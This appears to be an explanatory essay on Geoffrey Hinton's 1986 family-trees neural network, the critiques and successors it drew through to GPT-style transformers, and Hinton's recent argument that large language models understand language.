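# Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 family-trees network and his claim that large language models descend from it

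## The 1986 network and what it learned about two families

The family-trees network is a small neural network that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton built in the mid-1980s at Carnegie Mellon University. A neural network is a program made of simple connected units, and each connection has an adjustable strength called a weight. Hinton's network took in a person's name and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", and output the relative or relatives who fit. Its training examples contained only names and relationship words, yet it came to represent each person by properties such as generation and nationality. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, now calls it a tiny language model. He regards it as the ancestor of today's large language models, which are networks with billions of weights or more that learn from a great deal of text to predict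 the next token (a word or piece of a word).

The fullest account of the network is Hinton's 1986 conference paper, *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), a much better-known article published in *Nature* on 9 October that year, used the same network and families as one of its demonstrations. Hinton dates the model to 1985 in later talks, for example in the lecture abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (University of Bristol). The work could well go back to that year, since *Nature* received the manuscript on 1 May 1986, but neither paper gives a date for the simulation.

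### Two theories of what a concept is

When Hinton began his career, most researchers in the field worked on symbolic AI, which treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols by explicit rules, and few defended neural networks. A symbolic program might store a family as a list of statements, such as (Colin has-father James), with rules for deriving more statements from them. Hinton gave his side of the dispute to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* in 2026. He recalled that Britain had room for only one "ideology" and that nearly everybody at Edinburgh, where he did his doctorate, thought neural networks were nonsense. He found more sympathy in San Diego, where he worked with the psychologist David Rumelhart.

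Hinton opened the 1986 paper with two competing theories of what a concept is. In the structuralist theory, a concept is defined by its relations to other concepts and has no inner essence. The obvious network for this theory has one unit per concept and represents the relations as connections between units. In the componential theory, a concept is a set of features. Buntz (2024), in *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI’s abilities*, a report of a later talk by Hinton, gives the example of lions and tigers, which are both large, carnivorous and feline. The obvious network for the componential theory has one unit per feature and represents a concept as a pattern of activity over many units, each of which also helps to represent other concepts. Such a pattern is called a distributed representation.

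Each theory leaves something out. If every concept has its own unit, the representation does not show that lions and tigers are similar, and what the network learns about one does not carry over to the other. Sets of features capture the similarity, but a set of features for John, Mary and hitting does not specify who hit whom. Hinton gave each role in a statement its own group of units, and the pattern of activity within a group represents whoever fills that role. In 1986 he presented this as a "fundamentally different method of representation" from the two obvious ones. In the talk that Buntz reports, he described it as a way to make the two theories work together.

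That left the question of who picks the features. Random patterns don't work because they make no two concepts usefully alike. If the experimenter picks good patterns by hand, the network hasn't done the interesting part, and Hinton conceded that many earlier demonstrations had this flaw. *Learning Semantic Features* (Hinton and Sejnowski, 1984) had already described learning features as a chicken-and-egg problem, because a feature of one object is useful only if it constrains the features of another, and the network has to learn those too. In the paper's very simple demonstration, objects came in pairs, one from each of two sets of eight, and a hidden rule linked each half of the first set to a half of the second with probability 0.9. After 5,000 pairs the network had found the halves. But the learning procedure ran very slowly on ordinary computers, and the family trees posed a harder version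 of the same problem.

### The families and the layers

Hinton invented two families of twelve people each, one English and one Italian, with family trees of the same shape. In the English family, Christopher and Penelope have two children, Arthur and Victoria, and Andrew and Christine have two, James and Jennifer. Victoria marries James, and their children are Colin and Charlotte. Arthur is married to Margaret, and Jennifer to Charles. Colin's Italian counterpart is Alfonso, and Charlotte's is Sophia. The twelve relationships are father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece.

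Each question pairs a person with a relationship. Only 104 of the 288 possible questions have an answer in the trees. Christopher's father, for instance, does not appear in them. The 104 questions have 112 answers, because Colin, Charlotte and their two Italian counterparts each have two uncles and two aunts. The two totals have caused some confusion. *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding*, a later paper by Paccanaro and Hinton on the same task, counts 112 triples of person, relationship and person. Hinton told Mitchell that he had 112 examples, 104 for training and 8 for testing. The 1986 figures are 104 examples, 100 for training and 4 for testing.

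The input layer has 24 units for people and 12 for relationships. To present Colin and "has aunt", the program switches on only one unit in each group. Because each item has its own unit, the code makes Colin no more similar to Charlotte than to Francesca. Hinton chose this code to make the problem hard, since it removes every local clue to the right features. He also thought that words work in much the same way. In a footnote, he observed that simple words with similar meanings do not generally have similar forms, so some process has to map a word's form onto its meaning. He added that this process would have to be far more complex for real language, because a word like "bank" is ambiguous and only the rest of the phrase can settle its sense.

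The 24 person units feed a group of 6 units, and the 12 relationship units feed a separate group of 6. The network now represents Colin as a list of six activity levels between 0 and 1, and "has aunt" as another such list. Each list is a feature vector, which researchers today also call an embedding. Both groups feed a central layer of 12 units, which is the first to combine information about the person and the relationship. The central layer feeds another 6 units, whose activity has to describe the answer, and those feed 24 output units, one per person. For this question, only the units for Margaret and Jennifer should come on.

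Each unit above the input layer multiplies the activity of every unit below it by the weight on the connection, adds the results to get a total x, and squashes x into the range from 0 to 1 with the function y = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The layers compute in turn, from bottom to top.

The number of weights follows from the layer sizes:

| Connections | Weights |
|---|---|
| 24 person inputs to 6 person units | 144 |
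| 12 relationship inputs to 6 relationship units | 72 |
| Both groups of 6 to 12 central units | 144 |
| 12 central units to 6 units below the output | 72 |
| Those 6 units to 24 outputs | 144 |
| Total | 576 |

Rumelhart and colleagues also describe biases, extra weights that each set how easily one unit comes on. With a bias for each of the 54 units above the input layer, the total number of weights is 630. In the talk that Buntz reports, Hinton put the total at around 1,000, which is the right order of magnitude but too high.

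Hinton called his choice of network somewhat arbitrary and wanted only to show that at least one network could do the task. He would have preferred a network that could fill in any missing term of a triple, but it would have needed more units and learned more slowly, so this one supplies only the third term.

### Training

The weights began as random numbers between −0.3 and +0.3, so the first outputs were meaningless. To improve them, Hinton measured how wrong the network was with a single number, the error E. E is half the sum of the squared differences between each unit's actual and target activity, taken over all 24 output units and all training questions. He counted any activity above 0.8 as fully on and any below 0.2 as fully off, because a unit can reach exactly 1 only with an infinite input, and training toward that target would have made the weights grow without bound.

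Back-propagation calculates how each weight contributed to the error, so that the program can adjust every weight to reduce it. It starts at the output units, where the error can be measured directly, and calculates how much the error would change if the activity of each unit changed slightly. It then uses the chain rule of calculus to find the effect of each weight leading into those units and of each unit in the layer below. It repeats this step for each lower layer until it reaches the bottom. The whole process takes about as much computing as the upward pass.

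Suppose, for example, that the output unit for Jennifer has an activity of 0.5 when it should be on. This is 0.3 short of 0.8, so the error changes with the unit's activity at a rate of −0.3. The squashing function has a slope of y(1 − y), where y is the unit's activity. Here the slope is 0.25, so the rate for the unit's total input is −0.3 × 0.25, or −0.075. If a unit in the layer below has an activity of 0.6, the rate for the weight between the two units is −0.075 × 0.6, or −0.045. Because this rate is negative, a larger weight would reduce the error, so the weight should go up a little.

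Hinton added up these rates over all the training questions before he changed anything. One pass through the questions is a sweep, and after sweep t each weight changed by

Δw(t) = −ε ∂E/∂w(t) + α Δw(t−1)

The term ∂E/∂w is the summed rate for that weight, and ε sets the size of the step. The last term adds a fraction α of the previous change, so a weight that has been moving steadily in one direction speeds up. Hinton compared the effect to a ball-bearing rolling down a surface inside a thick liquid. He set ε to 0.005 and α to 0.5 for the first 20 sweeps, then raised them to 0.01 and 0.9.

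Hinton trained the network for 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the 104 questions. After every weight change, he also shrank each weight by 0.2%, a technique called weight decay. He said he did this to make the weights easier to interpret. Weights that don't help reduce the error fade towards zero, and the size of the remaining weights shows how useful they are. Without decay, the network reached negligible error after only 573 sweeps, but Hinton gives no separate test result for that version.

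Rumelhart and colleagues credited David Parker and Yann Le Cun with independently finding variants of back-propagation. Hinton told Mitchell that his own group's contribution was to show that the procedure could learn representations. He did not present it in 1986 as an account of the brain, noting that it runs every connection backwards, which is quite unlike anything known to happen there.

### What the six person units encoded

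Using one input unit per person makes the next layer easier to interpret. Since only one person unit is on at a time, the activity of a unit in the next layer depends on a single incoming person weight, plus its bias. Readers can look for a pattern in that unit's 24 weights, one per person, to work out what it encodes.

Hinton found that the first of the six person units mainly separated the English from the Italians. The second encoded generation, with low, intermediate and high activity for the three generations, although nothing in the training examples mentions generations or suggests that there are three. The sixth encoded the branch of the family a person belongs to. He did not label the other three units in the paper. When he told Mitchell in 2026 that one could interpret all six components, he named the same three features.

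Most of the units did not encode nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had very similar feature vectors. The network could therefore use most of what it learned about one family for the other.

None of the six person units encoded sex. Hinton argued that the relationship words made it redundant. An aunt is female whether the question is about Colin or Charlotte, and the other eleven relationship words also determine the sex of the answer. One of the six relationship units only predicted that sex. He reasoned that the sex of the person in the question would have been more useful if the relationships had included a word like "spouse". The features depended on what the task required, so even a property as basic as sex could be missing from the vector for Colin.

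Features are useful because they allow what Hinton called micro-inferences, small regularities for inferring some features of one item from features of others. In the example of Colin and "has aunt", Colin belongs to the youngest generation and an aunt is one generation older than her niece or nephew, so the answer belongs to the middle generation. Colin is English and so are his relatives. An aunt is female. Together these leave Margaret, Jennifer and Victoria. Victoria is Colin's mother, so some further feature has to rule her out. None of these steps is specific to Colin. The step about generations works equally well for uncles, mothers and fathers in both families, so a network that has it needs far less machinery than one with a separate unit for every fact.

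Hinton compared this to how scientists look for terms that let them state laws. Chemists had to group very different-looking substances as acids, salts and bases before they could express the regularities among them. He acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, because scientists would not normally be satisfied with a theory made up of a very large number of statistical "laws".

The evidence for the features is more direct than the evidence for the micro-inferences. The 1986 paper shows the weights from the input units to the two groups of six units, where the features are visible, but not the weights of the central layer, where person and relationship combine. It is reasonable to infer from the features and from the network's answers to new questions that it used rules like the one about generations, but Hinton did not read those rules off the weights.

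### Four held-out questions

By the end of training, the network answered all 100 training questions correctly. Hinton reasonably did not find this surprising, since the network had nearly six weights per question and so had plenty of room to fit each answer separately. Its performance on the four questions he had kept out of training is more telling. He trained the network twice from different random weights, and one run got all four right while the other got three. An answer counted as right if the correct output units were above 0.5 and all the others were below it. This was a looser standard than the 0.8 and 0.2 used in training, and the correct units were less sharply separated from the others than on the training questions. In every test case shown, the network also slightly activated the unit for the corresponding person in the other family, which would be expected if the two families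 shared most of their features.

A method that relied on direct correlations between inputs and outputs would do very badly on such questions. Suppose the held-out question is who Colin's father is. The answer is James, but James never appears in training as an answer to a question about Colin, whereas Victoria, Charlotte and several others do. Colin's input unit therefore counts as evidence against James. The relationship unit helps little, because James is the answer to only one of the eleven questions about fathers in the training set, the one about Charlotte. Together, the two units would favour almost any other father. Finding James depends on what Colin has in common with other people, which the correlation between any one input unit and any one output unit does not capture.

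The network is also extremely unlikely to have answered correctly by chance, because an answer counts as correct only if all 24 output units are right. Quinlan, who later gave the same task to a rule-learning program, pointed this out in *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations* (1990).

Still, seven correct answers out of eight are too few to show how well the network generalizes. Even if the eight were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from a little under one half to almost 100%. They were probably not independent, because Hinton mentions only the starting weights as different between the runs, so the eight answers seem to concern the same four questions. The test was also easy, because the network had already seen 96% of the questions. Paccanaro and Hinton later acknowledged that it had trouble when many more triples were missing. Rumelhart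 and colleagues made none of this clear in *Nature*. They reported only that the network generalized correctly to the four cases, and left out the run with a mistake. The example nevertheless seems to have influenced the journal's decision, as Hinton told Mitchell that one of the referees later named it as the reason the paper was accepted.

Hinton was more careful in the conference paper about what the test meant. He would have liked to say that the training examples implicitly contain the information about how to generalize, and that the network had correctly extracted it. He explained that this would require a general theory of how a learner ought to generalize from examples, whatever the subject. "Unfortunately, we know of no such theory", he wrote, so he could show only that the procedure gave sensible results in particular domains.

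## From the family-trees network to large language models, 1986 to 2022

All four of Hinton's held-out questions concerned people who also appeared in the family-trees network's training questions. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Gary Marcus (1998) concluded that such a network could not give sensible answers about somebody new. Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, was attacking the idea that neural networks could replace rules and variables in explanations of the mind, and the family-trees network was one of his three main examples.

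Marcus's argument depends on what he called the training space. Suppose each input is a list of features that are either on or off. An input lies inside the training space if each feature's value occurred somewhere in training, even if the combination is new. A single new value puts it outside. He argued that people often extend a rule to cases outside the training space and that networks trained by back-propagation cannot.

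Marcus demonstrated this with a network that had to copy a string of ten binary digits. After training on all 1,024 strings, it copied them correctly. After training only on strings that ended in 0, it produced 1111111110 when given 1111111111. More units, more layers and different step sizes made no difference. Marcus accepted that the final 0 was a reasonable inference, since the last digit had always been 0 in training. But the adults he tested informally on a shorter version all copied the final 1.

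### A new person in the family-trees network

Suppose Hinton had given the network a 25th person but left that person out of every training question. The new input unit would always have an activity of 0, so the rate for each of its six weights would be zero on every question. Only weight decay would change them, shrinking each to 0.998¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%, of its starting size after 1,500 sweeps. A weight that started at the maximum of 0.3 would end at about 0.015. Switching on the new unit would therefore hardly affect the six person units, and the network would give almost the same answers for any newcomer. The newcomer's output unit would have a target of "off" for all 100 questions, so the network would learn to keep it off.

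Marcus's own example is that someone who hears that Abel is the sibling of Cain can immediately infer that Cain is the sibling of Abel. "Sibling" isn't one of Hinton's twelve relationships, but "brother" works just as well for two men. Training the network on the first fact would change the weights from Cain's input unit and the weights to Abel's output unit. Asking who Abel's brother is switches on Abel's input unit, which has never been on before, and nothing in the network shows that this unit and Abel's output unit stand for the same man.

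Hinton had recognized this difficulty in 1986. He asked how anyone knows that the John in "John hit Mary" has anything to do with the John in "Mary divorced John". In an earlier design of his, each concept had one central representation that was translated into a separate one for each role. He did not pursue that idea in the 1986 paper.

Marcus returned to the network in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. In the chapter "Relations between Variables", he pointed out that Hinton had tested it only inside the training space. The network's answers to the held-out questions are evidence that it found features it could use across the people in its training data, but not that it learned what a brother is in any family.

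The 1986 paper contains a partial reply. Hinton imagined that the network had learned enough about a new person, Jane, to represent her as old. Given a query about her husband, it would predict someone old, because the micro-inference about husbands and ages applies to anyone with the right features. Adding Jane requires only six new input weights, so a few facts might be enough to set them. But Hinton did not test this, and it does not help with Cain and Abel, where a human learner needs only one fact and Abel appears in that fact only as the answer.

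Marcus also considered the obvious fix of describing people using shared features, so that no newcomer is entirely new. He objected that this fails when a question has two answers. Suppose units 1 and 2 stand for Arthur, 3 and 4 for Victoria, 1 and 3 for Penelope, and 2 and 4 for a man called Mike. To name Penelope's children, Arthur and Victoria, the network has to switch on all four units, which is also the pattern for Penelope and Mike.

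Today's language models use a version of this repair and avoid the problem by giving the answers one after another. They split an unusual name such as Dweezil into word pieces that all occurred in training, and the surrounding text can supply facts about the person. They can also copy words from earlier in the text. Marcus had trained a network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose", but it could not complete "a blicket is a". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, described components of transformers that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Given "a blicket is a", such a component can find the first "a" and predict "blicket".

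This is close to the kind of operation Marcus said a network would need, one that works the same way whatever it is applied to. He claimed that the popular designs of the time were incapable of it, not that all neural networks were. His example of the brothers has held up better for facts a model must recall from its weights than for facts in its prompt. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues trained language models on invented facts stated in one order and found that the models generally could not answer questions that put them in the other order. When the fact was in the prompt, the models could reverse it.

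### Two other programs for the same families

A rule-learning program can apply its rules to people who were not in its training data. FOIL, which the computer scientist J. R. Quinlan described in *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations*, looks for rules such as "A is an aunt of B if A is a sister of C and C is the mother of B". It starts each rule with no conditions and adds them one at a time, favouring those that keep many true cases and exclude false ones. It scores a condition by multiplying the number of true cases kept by the information gained about each. In Quinlan's example from another task, 18 of 72 candidates are true, so it takes log₂(72/18) = 2 bits to identify one as true. A condition that leaves ten true candidates and no false ones gains 2 bits for each, so it scores 10 × 2 = 20. When a rule is complete, FOIL sets aside the cases that the rule covers and looks for another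 rule.

Quinlan gave FOIL 100 of the 104 family questions, chosen at random, and tested it on the other four. Over 20 such trials, it got 78 of 80 questions right, while Hinton's network got 7 of 8. This is weak evidence that FOIL was more accurate, because if the two were equally accurate, at least one of the three mistakes would fall among the network's eight answers about a quarter of the time. More importantly, FOIL's rules use variables instead of names, so they apply to any family. But Quinlan built those variables in, and FOIL can define a relationship only in terms of the ones it already has, so it would not come up with a feature like generation.

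Hinton returned to the problem around 2000 with Alberto Paccanaro. The Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit's *Geoffrey E. Hinton's Publications* lists a technical report on their method, linear relational embedding, from March 2000. The method represents each person as a vector and each relationship as a matrix, a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another. Multiplying Colin's vector **a** by the matrix R for "aunt" should give a point close to the vector **b** of one of his aunts. The probability of **b** is

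P(**b**) = exp(−‖R**a** − **b**‖²) / Σᵢ exp(−‖R**a** − **v**ᵢ‖²)

where the sum runs over the vectors **v**ᵢ of all 24 people. Training raises the probability of correct answers. Without the denominator, the program could make every distance zero by shrinking all the vectors and matrices to nothing. Paccanaro and Hinton therefore kept it at the start and gradually reduced its influence. Each person has the same vector in questions and answers, which removes the problem of the two Abels.

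Paccanaro and Hinton left out 28 of the 112 triples, a much harder test than leaving out 4%, and reported that the system could generally still complete all 112. They called the results much better than Quinlan's or Hinton's. But they counted an answer as correct if it named one of Colin's two aunts, while the earlier tests required both. In a further experiment, they added a "don't know" answer and asked all 288 possible questions. The system almost always recognized the questions that had no answer.

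### From two families to ordinary text

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman took a different direction with a network that receives a sentence one word at a time and predicts the next word. Marcus describes it in *Multilayer Perceptrons*, another chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*. After each word, the network copies the activity of its middle layer into a set of context units. These feed back into that layer along with the next word, so the prediction can depend on earlier words. Elman trained the network on sentences from an artificial grammar with 23 words, and it could often continue strings as complicated as "boys who chase dogs".

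Elman's choice of task, predicting the next word, was very important for what came later. The correct answer is the next word in the text, so any text can serve as training data and nobody has to prepare a list of questions. Marcus doubted how much the results showed about generalization, because Elman's test sentences came from the same source as his training sentences. Elman's network was a variation on a 1986 design by Michael Jordan.

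Most people who built practical language models at the time used counts of word sequences. An n-gram model estimates the probability of the next word from how often it followed the previous one or two words in a collection of text. Most longer sequences never occur in the collection, and the model can't use its counts for "cat" to make predictions about "dog".

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues dealt with both problems in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003). As Gregory Gundersen's 2025 essay *A History of Large Language Models* explains, their model keeps a table with one row of numbers, called a feature vector, for each word in the vocabulary. A neural network takes the rows for the last few words and computes a probability for every possible next word. Back-propagation adjusts the table and the network together. If "cat" and "dog" have similar rows, training on "The cat is walking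 on the sidewalk" also makes the same sentence about a dog more likely. On two collections of text, the model's perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, was about 24% and 8% lower than that of the best n-gram model.

The family-trees network already had such a table. Switching on Colin's input unit selects the six weights that lead from it, so the 144 weights between the person inputs and the six person units form a table of 24 rows and six columns. A person and a relationship also work like a two-word context for predicting a third word. Bengio and colleagues used the same table for every position in the context, trained their network on ordinary text, and had it produce probabilities. They acknowledged the connection, citing Hinton's 1986 paper and Elman's for distributed representations of symbols, and they cited linear relational embedding as an improvement on Hinton's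 approach.

The model was slow to train, and n-grams remained the usual choice for almost another decade. Gundersen sees 2012 as the turning point. That year Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest with a large network trained on graphics processors. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Hinton thus also influenced language models by helping to persuade researchers that large neural networks were worth training.

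In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google published word2vec, which made learning word vectors much faster by removing most of the network. One version predicts the words around a given word, and another predicts a word from its neighbours. Because it could learn from billions of words, its vectors captured many relationships as roughly constant differences. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". But word2vec gives each word the same vector in every sentence.

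### "Bank" and the transformer

Hinton had identified this limitation in his 1986 footnote about "bank", which implies that a program cannot work out each word's meaning separately. This problem did not arise in the family-trees network because every name referred to one person.

The transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), deals with it through attention. Researchers had already used attention in translation networks, but the transformer relied on it much more heavily. For each token, the network computes three new vectors from the current one: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query **q**ᵢ of token i with the key **k**ⱼ of each token j, and converts the results into proportions that add up to 1:

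aᵢⱼ = exp(**q**ᵢ·**k**ⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(**q**ᵢ·**k**ₘ/√d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The network mixes the value vectors in these proportions and uses the result to adjust the vector for token i. If the query for "bank" in the phrase "river bank" scores 2 against "river" and 1 against "bank" itself, the proportions are about 0.73 and 0.27, so "river" has a large effect on the new vector for "bank". The proportions would be different in another phrase, whereas the family-trees network always combined its two inputs through the same weights.

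The transformers in OpenAI's GPT models compute each token's vector from only that token and the ones before it. In "the bank of the river", the vector for "bank" cannot reflect "river", so the right sense of "bank" has to be represented in the vectors for later tokens. The first GPT, in 2018, had about 117 million weights, and GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion. Training on next-token prediction alone enabled GPT-3 to attempt many tasks from a description or a few examples in its prompt. For ChatGPT, released in November 2022, OpenAI added training on example answers written by people and on people's ratings of the model's answers.

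| | Family-trees network (1986) | GPT-3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One person and one relationship | A sequence of tokens |
| Context length | 2 items | Up to 2,048 tokens |
| Output | The whole set of correct people | A probability for each of about 50,000 possible next tokens |
| Error measure | Squared difference from the target activities | Negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token |
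| Size | 576 weights, or 630 with biases | 175 billion weights |
| Training data | 100 questions, 1,500 times each | About 300 billion tokens, most of them seen no more than once |
| Attention | None | In each of 96 layers |

GPT-3 has about 300 million times as many weights as the family-trees network, but its training data is larger by an even greater factor. It has only about 0.6 weights per training token, so relative to its data, it has far less capacity than the family-trees network to fit every example separately.

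The difference in output reflects a choice that Hinton discussed in 1986. He wrote that when a question has several answers, a network with some randomness could reasonably pick one of them. His network had no randomness, so he made it give all of them. By contrast, if half of the relevant sentences in a language model's training text name Margaret as Colin's aunt and half name Jennifer, the model's error is lowest when it gives each name a probability of 0.5, and a program can then pick one at random.

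### Two senses of "ancestor"

When Hinton calls the family-trees network the ancestor of today's models, he could mean that it contained an important idea first or that later researchers built on it. There is good evidence of both for learned feature vectors. Besides the citation by Bengio and colleagues, one of the word2vec papers cites the 1986 *Nature* article as one of the earliest uses of word representations. But the family-trees network had nothing like attention, and Vaswani and colleagues cited neither of the 1986 papers. All the later models depend on back-propagation, but this connects them more to the training procedure, which had several inventors, than to the family-trees network itself.

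Next-word prediction has roots older than the family-trees network. In 1913 the mathematician Andrey Markov analysed the sequence of letters in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, generated imitation English from the frequencies of letters and words, and in 1951 he had people guess the next letter of a text to estimate how predictable English is. The error measure in the GPT column of the table comes from his theory. If a language model is a program that learns from text how probable each next word is, n-gram models have a better claim to be the ancestor than the family-trees network, which was not trained on sentences. But the family-trees network had a way for similar words to share what the model learns, which plain n-gram counts lack.

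Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has long argued that Hinton receives credit for other people's work, points to an earlier neural text predictor that he and Stefan Heil published in 1996. It estimated the probability of each possible next character from the few before it, and they used it to compress German newspaper articles. Bengio and colleagues cited this work too. It is closer to GPT than the family-trees network in its task and training data, though it worked with characters and had no table of word vectors. Both it and Elman's network weaken Gundersen's description of the 2003 model as the first to apply distributed representations to language modelling.

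Schmidhuber also claims to have had the idea of attention early. In 1991 he described a network that sets the weights of a second network according to the input. He and two colleagues showed in 2021 that a design of this type is mathematically equivalent to a simplified form of attention, which supports his claim. Vaswani and colleagues did not cite the 1991 work either, so there is little sign that they built on it.

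## Hinton's argument since 2023 that language models understand

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 and has since used the family-trees network in many talks to argue that large language models understand language. In *Two Paths to Intelligence*, the abstract of a keynote to computational linguists that July, Hinton (2023) promised a "forty year history of neural net language models" and a discussion of whether such models understand what they are saying. At the University of Toronto in October, he spent almost twenty minutes on "The first neural net language model and how it works", according to a chapter list that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. He again presented the network as an ancestor of large language models in the Romanes Lecture at Oxford in February 2024. The student newspaper Cherwell reported that he also promised to explain in the lecture why he thinks AI "understands".

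Accounts of Hinton's talks in Las Vegas in August 2024, Bristol in June 2025 and Hobart in January 2026 mention the network. Kalvapalle's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* (2025), which covers a lecture in June 2025, mentions only "early experiments in the 1980s". Two official accounts that concentrate on Hinton's warnings, the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* and MIT IMES's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2026), do not mention the network. The MIT account describes a May 2026 lecture that Hinton called "a brief and biased history of AI".

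### The steps of the argument

Hinton's own abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* contains the argument in its most compact form:

1. The family-trees network "did not store any sentences but it could complete sentences correctly", including new ones. It did this by turning words into features and letting the features interact.
2. Large language models are descendants of this network and work in the same way.
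3. They are also "by far the best model we have of how people understand language".
4. So they understand language "in much the same way as we do".

The "sentences" were three-term statements such as (Colin has-father James), and the evidence about new ones is that the network answered seven out of eight correctly. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), an unofficial summary of the Hobart talk, traces large language models back to the network through Bengio's work and the transformer. It dates Bengio's work to about 1995 and the transformer to about 2015, both a few years too early. In another lecture that Stellar Moments summarized, Hinton listed what had changed since 1985: more words as input, more layers and more complex interactions between features.

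In Las Vegas, Hinton replied to the common criticism that language models are just autocomplete by saying that this describes older programs. Buntz quotes his example. Given "fish and", such a program would suggest "chips" because "fish and chips" occurs many times in its records. A large language model predicts from the features of the words. It might suggest "chips" after "haddock and" even if that phrase were rare in its training text, because haddock has much in common with other fish. The family-trees network shows the difference on a small scale, since counts of past answers would have favored wrong answers to its held-out questions.

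This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the models look up phrases. Whether prediction from features amounts to understanding is a separate question, which Hinton answered in Las Vegas by defining understanding that way. He described how a model converts words to features, the features interact, and the results predict the features of the next word. "That is understanding", he said. By this definition, the family-trees network understood what an aunt is, with 576 weights and no information about people beyond who is related to whom. Hinton could accept this and say that understanding comes in degrees, but many of his critics would take it as a sign that the definition is too broad.

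In more recent talks he has compared words to Lego blocks. According to an attendee's notes on the Toronto lecture, by justunsix in *Frontiers of AI*, Lego blocks can approximate any three-dimensional shape, and words can similarly model anything. In the Hobart version, each word is a block with thousands of dimensions that changes shape to suit its context. It has hands on long flexible arms, and gloves that fit the hands of other words. Understanding a sentence means deforming the blocks until the hands and gloves fit together, which Hinton describes more technically as "associating mutually compatible feature vectors with the words in the sentence". His example is "She scrummed him with the frying pan". Nobody has heard the verb before, but the other words leave little doubt that she attacked him.

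The hands and gloves illustrate the queries and keys in a transformer reasonably well, but they fit the family-trees network poorly because Colin's feature vector there was the same in every question. The network therefore understands under the Las Vegas definition but seems not to under the Hobart definition. If Hinton prefers the Hobart definition, the network can still show how features are learned, but it is no longer a small, fully visible example of understanding.

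### Do people work this way?

The conclusion depends most on the claim about people. Hinton defends that claim partly by citing the network's origins. "It was introduced as a theory of how people learn what words mean", he said in Las Vegas. The 1986 paper partly supports this, since he presented it to the Cognitive Science Society and compared his input units to words. But he did not test the network against data on human learners or claim that brains use back-propagation. He took the procedure's success as a reason to look for more plausible ones. Even if the network was introduced as a theory of how people learn, that theory may be wrong.

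Hinton has some independent evidence from people's intuitions. In an oral-history interview for the University of Edinburgh in June 2024, he asked whether it is more plausible that all cats are female and all dogs male, or the reverse, though both are absurd. He said that men immediately choose the first, while women are less sure. Logic cannot explain the preference, but a comparison of features can, if these men represent cats as more like women than like men. The family-trees network made a similar association when it slightly activated the Italian counterpart of an English answer. The example makes it plausible that people use something like feature vectors for quick judgements of similarity, but it falls far short of showing how they understand a sentence.

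Hinton's remaining argument is that language models work, whereas symbolic AI researchers "could never make it work". This is a reasonable basis for taking the models seriously as a theory of human language. But if their success is the main reason to think that people understand through features, it cannot also independently confirm that the models resemble people. Independent confirmation would require evidence about how brains process language.

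Hinton sees another resemblance to people in the way models make things up. His example is John Dean, the White House lawyer who testified about the Watergate cover-up without knowing that President Nixon had taped their conversations. According to Hinton, Dean described meetings that never happened but was telling the truth as he remembered it. "We don't store memories; we generate them", Hinton said. His account of the testimony overstates Dean's errors. The psychologist Ulric Neisser compared the testimony with the tapes of two meetings that did take place. In *John Dean's Memory* (1981), he reported that Dean got much of what was said wrong but was right about the basic facts of the cover-up. The example still works as a defence, because Dean plainly understood the events he misremembered. A model's inventions therefore do not prove that it understands nothing, though they are not evidence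 that it does understand either.

### What Hinton wrote about understanding and storage in 1986

Hinton was more cautious about understanding in the 1986 paper. After explaining why a unit for the feature "old" is useful, he offered another way to describe the unit that would avoid "awkward questions about whether the network really understands what old means". One can list the people for whom the unit is active instead of saying that its activity means a person is old. Each unit then divides the people into two sets, and in a good representation these divisions make the domain's regularities easy to express. Hinton added in a footnote that intermediate activity levels produce borderline cases.

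This does not contradict his present view, because he left the question open, but it shows that one can describe everything the network does without the word "understand". The changes since then are the performance of much larger models and Hinton's willingness to define understanding by the mechanism.

His wording about storage has changed more. He now says that the network stored no sentences, but in 1986 he wrote that micro-inferences "store propositions by encoding the underlying regularities of a domain", and he called this a "form of storage" whose advantage is sensible generalization. The two statements are compatible if he now uses "store" only for keeping the sentences themselves. The network kept no list of statements and had no unit set aside for each one, but it could regenerate the answers to all 100 training questions from its weights.

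The narrower meaning makes the claim easier to defend but weaker as evidence, because no network of this kind keeps a list of sentences, even one that has fitted every training example separately and learned nothing general. The family-trees network had enough weights to fit its examples that way. The evidence that it didn't is the features it learned and its answers on held-out examples. Hinton's argument would be just as strong if he relied on that evidence and dropped the remark about storage.

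He comes close to this in an example from the Hobart talk. He asked GPT-4, without access to the web, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It answered that both are chain reactions, with very different scales of time and energy. Hinton argues that a model with limited connections has to find deep similarities to fit in so much knowledge. This is the 1986 argument for micro-inferences, applied on a larger scale. A single question is weak evidence, though, because the training text may already contain the comparison.

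### Four objections

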